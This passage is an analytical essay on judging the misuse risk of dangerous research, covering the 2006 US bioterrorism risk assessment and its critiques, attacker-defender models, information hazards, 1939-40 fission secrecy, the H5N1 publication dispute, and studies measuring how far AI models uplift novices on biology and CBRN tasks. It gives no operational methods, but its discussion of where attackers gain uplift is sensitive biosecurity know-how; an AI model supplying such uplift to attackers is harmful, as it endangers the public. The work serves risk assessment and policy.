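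Hart and Honoré thought a person can also be at fault for giving someone else an opportunity to do harm. In the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery, and the court made the decorator pay for it. The thief had acted freely, but the decorator was still liable because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. A laboratory that leaves its freezers unlocked is in much the same position.

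Reviewing an experiment is also a different task from assigning blame afterwards. Reviewers have to compare the probable results of approving it with those of refusing, and a death from a foreseeable attack counts as much in that comparison as a death from a leak. The expected benefits also depend on other people's free choices, since the influenza paper will save nobody unless vaccine makers choose to use it. A reviewer who ignores terrorists because they make their own choices should, to be consistent, ignore the vaccine makers too.

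A reviewer who counts foreseeable misuse only has to weigh its risk against the benefits of the research. Rejecting every experiment that someone could misuse would rule out almost all research, since nearly all useful knowledge could help somebody do harm. For most research, the chance of serious misuse is so small that the benefits easily outweigh the risk. When the risk is too great, a reviewer can consistently hold that a terrorist would bear the blame for an epidemic and still refuse the experiment that would make it possible. To weigh the risk, the reviewer needs some idea of how likely the misuse is.

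### Multiplying three factors

Security analysts often use this formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that somebody attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) recommended the product of these three as a rough first indicator of how serious a terrorist threat is. If the chance of an attempt is 10% a year, one attempt in five succeeds and a success kills 1,000 people, the risk is 20 expected deaths a year.

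The arithmetic is the same as in Klotz's estimate for laboratory leaks, with an attempted attack in place of an escape. An assessor can learn a good deal about vulnerability and consequence from biology, medicine and the state of the defences. Only threat has no counterpart in a leak, because it depends on somebody deciding to attack.

The factors also influence one another. If the influenza experiment gave an attacker uplift, it would raise the chance of success, and if it produced a more dangerous virus, it would raise the consequence. Either change could make an attack more attractive and so raise the threat. Brown and Cox (2011), *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describes another connection, using a hypothetical attacker who strikes only on a day when the chance of success has reached some chosen level. A patient attacker might wait for 90% and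 an impatient one for 50%. The patient attacker strikes less often, but each attack is more likely to succeed, so the assessor can't put a number on threat or vulnerability without knowing how the attacker decides when to strike.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security made the most ambitious attempt to calculate these factors for biological attacks. A 2004 presidential directive had called for regular assessments to guide biodefence spending, and the department completed the first in 2006. Its contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, considered 28 biological agents. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) reports that 27 were natural pathogens and one was engineered.

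Battelle used an event tree, a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. A reactor's tree might start with a broken pipe and then branch according to whether a pump starts or a valve closes. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the department's tree had 17 stages, starting with how often terrorists would try to attack and going on to their choice of target and agent. Five were chances for the authorities to intercept or detect the attack. The other 12 were decisions by the terrorists, and the tree assigned probabilities to them just as a reactor's tree does to whether a pump starts.

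Experts supplied the probabilities, giving a range of values for each instead of a single figure. The tree for one agent could in principle require more than 5,000 probabilities, and the largest of the 28 trees contained 192,928 possible sequences of events. A computer drew 500 sets of values from the experts' ranges, worked through the tree for each set, and combined the results with estimates of how many people each attack would kill. The main product was a chart ranking the agents by risk.

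The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) found the calculations mostly consistent with accepted practice in fields such as reactor safety, but warned that event trees were not designed to represent intelligent adversaries. The final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was much harsher. The review committee unanimously concluded that the assessment should not be used to make decisions until the department had corrected it.

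The National Research Council's central objection was that the department's tree took as inputs the experts' estimates of how likely terrorists were to choose each course of action. For decisions this complicated, the council argued, those probabilities should be outputs of the analysis. If scientists discovered that one of the 28 agents was far more effective than they had thought, the estimated deaths from that agent would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose it would stay where the experts had set it. A dangerous experiment can produce this kind of discovery, and the tree would then account for the virus being deadlier but not for the possibility that more people would want it.

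The stage that dealt with repeated attacks had a similar fault. The committee found an error in the mathematics. If every further attack has a 90% chance of escaping interception, the average number of attacks after a first success is 10 in total, but the department's formula gave 1.25. DHS later conceded only one mistake in the whole assessment and said that it had not affected the results. The committee thought that even a correct formula would be misleading, because a first attack changes the conditions for later ones. The government altered its defences after September 2001, so any probabilities that experts had estimated beforehand would have been out of date.

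Some of the criticism was less convincing. Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, suggested that the same method would have made the risk of the September 2001 attacks look insignificant. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the choice of aircraft as weapons, and then multiplied them. Any single detailed plan looks improbable in an event tree, but the total risk is the sum over all the plans, and many small probabilities can add up to a large one. The tree goes wrong in how it divides the probability between plans, since terrorists concentrate on the ones they expect to work.

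The chart also gave only relative risks. The department had divided each agent's risk by the total, so the 28 figures added up to one. The committee imagined that a germ detector as cheap as a smoke alarm, together with quarantine, cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third. This would not have changed any figure on the chart. Such a ranking can help a government decide which vaccine to buy first, but reviewers could not use it to judge whether an experiment was risky enough to stop.

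### The department's defence

In its published reply to a draft of the final report, DHS (2008) accepted many of the recommendations, including the need for better models of adversaries, and objected mainly to the advice to stop using the assessment. It said that the experts had discussed the terrorists' aims and ways of deciding before giving their probabilities, and so had already accounted for the enemy's intelligence in the numbers. It added that Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had agreed at a meeting that experts could do this.

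An intelligence analyst who has followed a group for years may have a fair idea of what it would choose today, but that estimate assumes today's defences. If the government buys a vaccine against the group's favourite agent, the group may switch to another, and the experts will have to redo their estimates. The assessment was meant to help the government compare purchases, but the experts could hardly revise thousands of probabilities for each one it might consider.

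DHS made a stronger case against the alternatives. The committee's models assumed that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage. The department replied that government specialists could not always predict this, even with models developed over the past decade, and that terrorists would have much less information. A realistic model would need to include the consequences that terrorists expect, and the department doubted that anyone could collect that information.

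It also cited the opinions of other specialists. Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell had polled leading risk analysts for the department and found them divided over event trees for terrorism. A simpler method that the department had run alongside the tree agreed with 75% to 80% of the tree's priorities. This agreement is reassuring only if the two methods did not rely on the same assumptions about terrorists. Ezell and von Winterfeldt later joined Steven Bennett, who had managed the assessment, in writing the 2010 article that recommended the three-factor formula. Brown, who had been on the committee, continued the dispute from the other side in the 2011 reply with Cox.

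The department did not persuade its reviewers. In 2010 another National Research Council committee examined the department's risk analysis more widely. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* reports the committee's conclusion that, except for natural disasters, none of the department's ways of analysing risk was good enough yet to guide its decisions.

### Attackers who choose

A risk estimate can depend heavily on how it treats attackers' choices. Suppose there are two targets, A and B. A successful attack does 100 units of damage at A and 80 at B. Attacks on either target succeed half the time, and in the past attackers have chosen A nine times in ten.

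A model with fixed probabilities calculates the expected damage from the next attack like this:

0.9 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 80 = 45 + 4 = 49

Now the defender puts guards on A, which cuts the chance of success there to 5%. The model gives:

0.9 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 80 = 4.5 + 4 = 8.5

If the attacker always picks the best target, the guards reduce the risk by only a fifth, though they seem to reduce it by more than four-fifths. Before the guards arrived, the expected damage was 50 units at A and 40 at B, so the attacker chose A. With the guards in place, the expected damage at A is only 5, so the attacker chooses B and the risk falls from 50 to 40.

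The risk may well lie between 8.5 and 40, since only some attackers will switch. If a share *s* of those who would have attacked A move to B instead, the risk is 8.5 + 31.5*s*. The old records contain no information about *s*, because nobody was guarding A when the recorded attacks took place.

The mistake can also lead the defender to spend money on the wrong thing. Suppose the same budget could pay for lighter security at both targets, reducing an attacker's chance of success at each to 25%.

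| Assumption about the attacker | No guards | Guards on A | Lighter guards on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A nine times in ten, whatever happens | 49 | 8.5 | 24.5 |
| Chooses the best target available | 50 | 40 | 25 |

The best policy is to concentrate the guards on A under the fixed-probability model, but to divide them under the model in which the attacker chooses a target. Concentrating them is better only if fewer than about half of the attackers switch targets.

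Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, developed the second approach with Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley in a paper for the journal *Risk Analysis*. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), Parnell explained that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can rank risks in the wrong order and may underestimate them. In their model, the defender first chooses preparations, such as a stockpile of vaccine. The attacker observes them and chooses an attack, and the defender then responds with whatever the preparations allow. Chance determines what neither side controls, such as whether an attack works and how soon anybody detects it.

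An analyst solves such a model by working backwards. For each combination of preparations and attack, the analyst finds the response that leaves the least damage. The attacker will pick the attack that does the most damage even after that response. The defender should therefore choose the preparations for which this worst case is least bad. In symbols, with *d* for the preparations, *a* for the attack and *m* for the response, the defender is looking for:

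min over *d* of [ max over *a* of ( min over *m* of expected damage(*d*, *a*, *m*) ) ]

The attacker's choice comes out of the calculation, as the committee wanted, and it changes whenever the defences change.

The committee's report included a similar model with a small numerical example. In *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood considered three possible attacks, each of which does 10 units of damage if the defender makes no preparations. One defence costs 2 units of money and changes the damage to 10, 5 and 7. It halves the damage from the second attack but is nearly worthless, because the attacker can still use the first. Another defence costs 3 and changes the damage to 6, 8 and 7. The attacker now chooses between the last two attacks, and if the defender divides the emergency effort evenly between preparing for each, the expected damage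 is 6.5 either way.

Attackers can also learn things that the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox imagine that attack plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and that either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting them to 200,000. An attacker who knows only this prefers B, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

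Suppose, however, that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker tries A. Heavy protection against B now saves an expected 540,000 lives, and light protection against both saves 576,000. The defender has the same information as before, so the best policy has changed only because the attacker can do some research. More research by the attacker can even help the defender, because an attacker who could test both plans would have a 28% chance of finding that neither works and giving up.

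Unlike a valve or filter, an attacker might read the risk assessment and react to it. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the authorities will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, and chooses the middle one. As a result, the attacks that the experts called most likely never happen. If the attacker instead trusted the experts and always chose the top attack, any ranking would come true, even one drawn up at random.

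### How clever to make the attacker

In most of these models, the attacker's only aim is to do as much damage as possible. The committee had some evidence for this in a captured al-Qaeda training manual, but other attackers have had different aims. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people in Oregon ill by contaminating restaurant food. They were rehearsing a plan to keep voters at home during a county election, and nobody died. A model in which the attackers wanted to kill as many people as possible would not have predicted their targets or the agent they used.

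The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* acknowledges that the assumption is pessimistic, because an attacker with a different aim will do less damage than the model predicts. The model's answer is therefore an upper limit. Planning for the worst attack is sensible for somebody who has to divide a fixed budget between defences. It is less helpful to the reviewers of an experiment, because almost any work on a dangerous pathogen looks intolerable if they assume that a brilliant reader with unlimited patience wants to kill everyone. They need to know how likely such a reader is, which the worst-case model does not estimate.

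Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues propose a compromise. They break the question of how likely an adversary is to attack a given target into simpler ones for experts to answer, such as what the adversary values and what it thinks its chances are. A model of rational choice then combines the answers into a probability for each action. This answers the department's complaint, because the attacker in the model can be badly informed or have unusual aims, and the committee's, because the probabilities change in response to new defences. The method still relies on expert guesses about what the adversary wants and believes, but experts can at least check these against what it has written and done.

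The committee also recommended red team exercises, which use no equations. People who have studied an enemy's culture, tactics and beliefs play the attackers and try to win. These exercises are an inexpensive way for planners to discover what they have overlooked, but they give no probabilities and cannot by themselves show which defence is the best value. They are nearly the opposite of a model that leaves people out, because they rely on participants to think as the attackers would.

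### What past attacks can show

If there were enough records of past attacks, such guesses would be unnecessary. An insurer can use hurricane records to draw a curve that gives the probability of losses above any chosen level. The National Academies' *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management* notes that such curves are much easier to construct for natural disasters and chemical accidents than for bioterrorism. The historical rates that Williams and colleagues report give a rough idea of how often people have attempted bioterrorism, and most of those attempts were small in scale.

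The record is far less informative about catastrophes. No known attacker has started a pandemic since the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. If something has not happened in *n* years, we can be 95% confident that its average rate is below about 3/*n* a year. For 51 years, that gives a range from zero to about 6% a year, and the top of the range would mean a 45% chance of a deliberate pandemic in the next decade.

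Analysts can combine a sparse record with their other beliefs, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* proposes a framework in which they revise their initial estimates as new indicators appear. With so few events, the initial estimates largely determine the revised ones. Suppose one analyst starts with a belief equivalent to having observed one attack in 20 years, and another starts with a belief equivalent to having observed one in 1,000 years. Both then add 51 years without an attack. The first now expects one attack in 71 years and the second expects one in 1,051 years, so their estimates still differ by a factor of almost 15.

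A long record can mislead too. Brown and Cox invented the following figures for more than 2,000 attacks of two types.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is the easier attack for elite and ordinary attackers alike. The overall success rate in the bottom row is four times as high for type A only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only that row, and doesn't know who carried out the attacks, will think type A is more likely to succeed and will spend money on stopping it. If better defences against type A then push both groups towards type B, the success rate within each group will roughly double.

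Expert judgement is not a reliable substitute for data. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts do slightly worse than random guessing. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, since Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments identified people who predict world events much better than chance. But those forecasters could learn from their mistakes because they answered many questions that were settled within months. Somebody who estimates the chance of a biological attack over several decades gets almost no feedback.

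History is more useful for judging how attackers respond to defences. After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. This is direct evidence about the share of attackers who switch, the quantity *s* in the toy example. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* looks for similar evidence in the past responses of al-Qaeda and associated groups, and in seized documents and posts on jihadist websites. Such a study measures one group's preferences, so it may be a poor guide to a different group or to a lone scientist.

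Past attempts also provide evidence about capability. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and in the 1990s it tried several times to attack people with biological agents. It failed each time, which suggests that such attacks were harder than many people had feared. Parnell, Smith and Moxley accept that ordinary probabilistic methods are still useful for judging capabilities, vulnerabilities and consequences, but add that past data may be a poor guide to future threats because adversaries' aims and abilities change. The cult's failures show how hard the task was with the knowledge available at the time. If an experiment removes one of the obstacles that defeated the cult, estimates based on those failures will understate the next attempt's chance of success.

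## Information hazards: when the danger depends on the reader

An attacker doesn't always need to steal a sample, because reading a published result may be enough. Information hazards, the risks of spreading true information, got their name from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011).

Bostrom's definition leaves out false information because the ways lies and mistakes hurt people are mostly obvious. It requires only a risk of harm. The research group Convergence Analysis points out that a paper on a worrying technology can therefore be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. The group would reserve the label for cases with a specific reason to expect harm, since otherwise it would apply to all of biology.

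### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom lists many information hazards, including trivial ones such as spoiling the end of a film. Four on his list matter most for experiments.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb or the combination of a safe. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission might be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needs. Showing that something is possible can have the same effect. After Hiroshima, governments that wanted an atomic bomb knew that one would work.

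An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards facts that are already public. There are many ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for an effective one, and anyone who singles out the most promising shortens the search. Attempts at secrecy can also draw attention. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer, and turned what Bostrom considers a rather dull book into a bestseller.

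A template hazard comes from an example that other people can imitate. In 1982 somebody in Chicago killed seven people by poisoning a common painkiller, and copycats later tampered with other products around the country. A successful experiment also gives people an example to copy. A single paper can create all four hazards at once.

How useful or dangerous a piece of information is depends partly on who receives it. The sentence "The spare key is under the blue flowerpot" is useful to the neighbour who feeds the cat, but dangerous if a burglar reads it. The owner learns nothing from it, and a stranger on another continent can do nothing with it.

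The danger of publishing a scientific fact can depend on who reads it. In 1940 the rate at which pure carbon absorbs neutrons was highly sensitive because a few physicists in Germany needed it and didn't have it. Almost anyone else could have read it harmlessly. Students can now look it up, and publishing it again would harm nobody.

### Counting the readers

A simple formula separates the facts about the readers from the facts about the result:

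added harm = *N* × *m* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

*N* is the number of readers who could follow the result and act on it, and *m* is the share of them who would try to do harm. *p*₁ is the chance that a reader who tries succeeds with the publication, and *p*₀ is the chance without it. The difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, is the uplift. *H* is the harm a success would do.

Suppose that 10,000 people could follow a paper, that it raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.01, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. The answer then depends on *m*:

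| Share of readers who would do harm | Expected hostile readers | Added chance of a successful attack | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| One in ten thousand | 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

The virus, the method and the paper are the same in both rows. A reviewer might well accept the first risk for the sake of a better vaccine but reject the second. No further experiment on the virus could show which row is right.

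Scientific knowledge helps most in estimating *H*, because an outbreak spreads in much the same way whether someone released the virus deliberately or by accident. It also helps a good deal in estimating uplift, since a virologist can judge which step of an attack a result makes easier and whether that step was the hard one. If the method is already published, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are nearly equal. The difference between them matters more than their ratio, because a result that quadruples a one-in-a-billion chance still leaves the attacker almost certain to fail.

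*N* depends on how much skill and equipment an attacker needs and on how many people have them. Many experts have been reassured by the need for "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people acquire only by working in a laboratory. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that experts should not be reassured, because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, *N* is larger than many people have assumed.

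There is hardly any evidence about the remaining quantity, *m*. Researchers can't recruit a sample of future mass murderers, and a survey would not find them because they would lie. Known attacks show that *m* is above zero, but they are too rare to show whether it is closer to one in a million or one in ten thousand.

The formula also implicitly assumes that hostile readers gain as much from a paper as other readers do. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 readers are experts who learn nothing new and the other 1,000 gain an uplift of 0.1. The average uplift is still 0.01. But if all the hostile readers are among the 1,000, the expected deaths in the first row rise from 100 to 1,000, and if they are all experts, the publication adds no deaths. A reviewer therefore needs to know both how many hostile readers there are and how much they already know.

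Finally, the formula includes only harm. The same paper may help vaccine makers or show health officials what to watch for, which could reduce deaths from both attacks and natural outbreaks.

### Fission research, 1939 to 1940

Physicists faced these questions long before anyone wrote them as a formula. In January 1939 they learned that a uranium nucleus could split when a neutron struck it. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, and a bomb might be possible.

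Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he had suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought the chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he was then considering.

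After the discovery of fission, Szilard approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked why, Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi objected that nobody would call 10% remote if it was their own chance of dying. Szilard later recalled that both men had wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

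In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was likely to do the crucial experiment. He warned that the work might lead to bombs and said he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Joliot did not answer. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy.

By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that each fission released about two neutrons. On 15 March, as they finished writing up their experiments, German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. The physicists sent off their papers the next day, but Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi still believed in publication but went along with the majority, and he arranged for *Physical Review* to delay printing the papers.

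Then news arrived that Joliot's group had already published that fission releases neutrons. Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons it released, which was the number that mattered. He and his friends cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made a discovery first, but that the journals not print them until it was safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

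The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists supported it, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr agreed to take part, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. But Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues expected somebody else to publish if they didn't. They needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. A press release had also wrongly stated that the Washington group had announced the French result, so the secret seemed to be leaking anyway.

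On 22 April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the War Office. Officially supported research followed in both countries.

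The paper's effect is hard to judge. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, so Germany was unlikely to overlook its potential for long, and the country never built a bomb. Joliot argued, in effect, that *p*₁ and *p*₀ were nearly equal because others would soon find the same thing, and the Columbia group already had. But his paper drew attention to the subject, and the readers who acted on it included the ones Szilard feared.

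Secrecy worked better in 1940. One reactor design used carbon to slow neutrons, which would work only if carbon absorbed very few of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found that it was low enough. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but George Pegram, who was in charge of physics at Columbia, asked Fermi not to publish it. Later that year, German scientists measured the absorption incorrectly, so they gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

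Weart thinks publishing the number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Secrecy also had a drawback, because the British did not know the number either and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. The Columbia physicists could not publish it for their allies without also giving it to their enemies.

In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, and the paper pointed to the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published an experiment showing the first step of the same process. They had failed to connect their work with fission, rather than misjudged their readers' intentions. A model with knowledge of physics but not of people might have made that connection.

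The Berkeley paper brought protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee was keeping sensitive American research out of the journals without any government involvement. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier, but that the country was now in many respects on a war footing. German troops were overrunning France at the time. Physicists had also learned more about uranium in those months, but Lawrence changed his mind because of the war.

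In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on fission. Their absence made him suspect a secret weapons programme, and he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own.

### The influenza papers

Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, to spread between ferrets, and submitted a paper about it. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether journals should publish the papers. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, by board members Imperiale and Casadevall, describes the fear at the time that anyone with basic virology skills could use the results to make a pandemic virus.

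The board first advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012 it considered revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared later that year.

Several things had changed between the two votes. For one, the compromise had turned out to be unworkable. Imperiale and Casadevall explain that a 1985 Reagan administration directive had left American fundamental research with only two options, open publication or classification. Scientists had done the influenza work in the open, so it was too late to classify it, and the government had no practical way to share the missing details only with people it trusted.

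The board also had better information about the virus. Early reports had suggested that Fouchier's version spread easily and killed the animals that caught it. The revised paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died of it. The board now concluded that the papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the genetic changes could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. In terms of the formula, the board had lowered its estimates of *H* and of the uplift, and raised its estimate of the benefits of publishing.

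The politics had also changed. In February, a World Health Organization meeting of mostly influenza specialists had favoured full publication. The US government announced new rules for overseeing dual-use research just before the board met. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the board's meeting to get the result they wanted.

The board's public reasons for its reversal included no new evidence about who might want to start an epidemic. Some of its briefings were secret, so its view of *m* may have shifted without outsiders knowing. On the public record, however, the reversal came mainly from facts about a virus, the law and the value of the research, even though fear of hostile readers had caused the dispute. This suggests that judging an information hazard involves more than judging people. The facts did not settle the matter either, since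 the six members who opposed the Rotterdam paper had seen the same evidence as the twelve who supported it.

In a later case, a journal did withhold the details. In 2013 scientists reported a new toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the paper without the toxin's genetic sequence and promised to keep the sequence confidential until there was an antidote. Other scientists therefore could not check the finding or start work on a treatment. Later research showed that existing antitoxins did work. The journal's decision was sensible given what it knew, but it delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

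### Measuring uplift on people

The influenza viruses could have escaped from the laboratory or helped an attacker. Some dangerous research produces nothing that could escape. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues reported that software for designing medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules, but they did not make any of the molecules. The work had no accident risk because there was no toxic substance to spill. The only danger was that somebody else might misuse the idea or the output.

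General AI models pose the same problem more broadly. They can explain published science to people who could not otherwise follow it, which may increase both *N* and *p*₁. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving the same tasks to novices with and without AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used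 AI.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI hindered people. Both groups considered YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

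The experiment was too small to rule out a useful amount of uplift. The researchers planned it assuming that 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it, and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. So few people finished that even a threefold increase in the odds of success could have gone undetected about a quarter of the time.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out what had gone wrong. For one task, they found that only 29 people in the AI group had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) had succeeded. The original analysis had implied a success rate of 21%, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. It had counted all 56 people who asked for the right materials, but many of them had also asked for wrong materials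 and used them.

The AI models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made the same mistakes. Hong and colleagues' result therefore applies to the tools of 2025. An estimate of uplift goes out of date when the tools improve, even if the biology and the users stay the same.

AI made a much bigger difference to work at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. Four of the sets also had results from experts working without AI, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. Nearly 90% of the people using AI gave no sign of difficulty with its safeguards. The design was weaker than a full randomised trial because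 ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the figure. It appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of right to wrong answers. Accuracy itself rose from 5% to 17%, or about 3.4-fold. The review is probably right, though, that AI helps more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Trials on novices could then understate the uplift for the readers most likely to succeed.

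The largest study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), recruited 527 non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used only public tools such as a search engine, another used an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which people had used AI.

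The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this threshold, and biological plans showed the least uplift. The developer then added safeguards, and in a second round of tests the model no longer met the threshold. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' grades were predictions.

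Each participant in that study received about a page describing an imaginary attacker's life, beliefs and motives. This description made the exercise more realistic, but it also gave every participant a hostile purpose. The study could therefore measure how much AI helped people pretending to be attackers, but not *m*, the share of real users who would want to attack.

Results also depend on what the comparison group can use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared a new model with Kimi K3, another AI model, rather than with the internet. This is a reasonable way to test what releasing one more model would add. The developers found no statistically significant difference and concluded that neither model gave novices material help. That conclusion does not follow from the comparison alone, since both models might help equally.

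In all these studies, researchers learned about uplift by watching people, and could not have calculated it from the biology or the AI's own scores. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, even professional forecasters expected far more people to succeed than did. How much a piece of information helps depends on whether people ask the right questions, recognise errors and keep going after a failure.

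Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus statement on AI safety research, call for more uplift studies, along with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Uplift alone is not enough to set such a threshold, because expected deaths also depend on *m*.

### When the warning is a hazard

Someone who discovers a dangerous result may want to warn people about it, but the warning can also reach an attacker. In Bostrom's example, a public debate about defending against viruses might lead an enemy to think that viruses are a better weapon than explosives. Defenders' conclusions about their weaknesses become more useful to an attacker as they become more accurate.

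The formula treats *m* as fixed, so it misses this effect. If publication changes the share of readers who attempt an attack from *m*₀ to *m*₁, the added harm becomes:

*N* × (*m*₁*p*₁ − *m*₀*p*₀) × *H*

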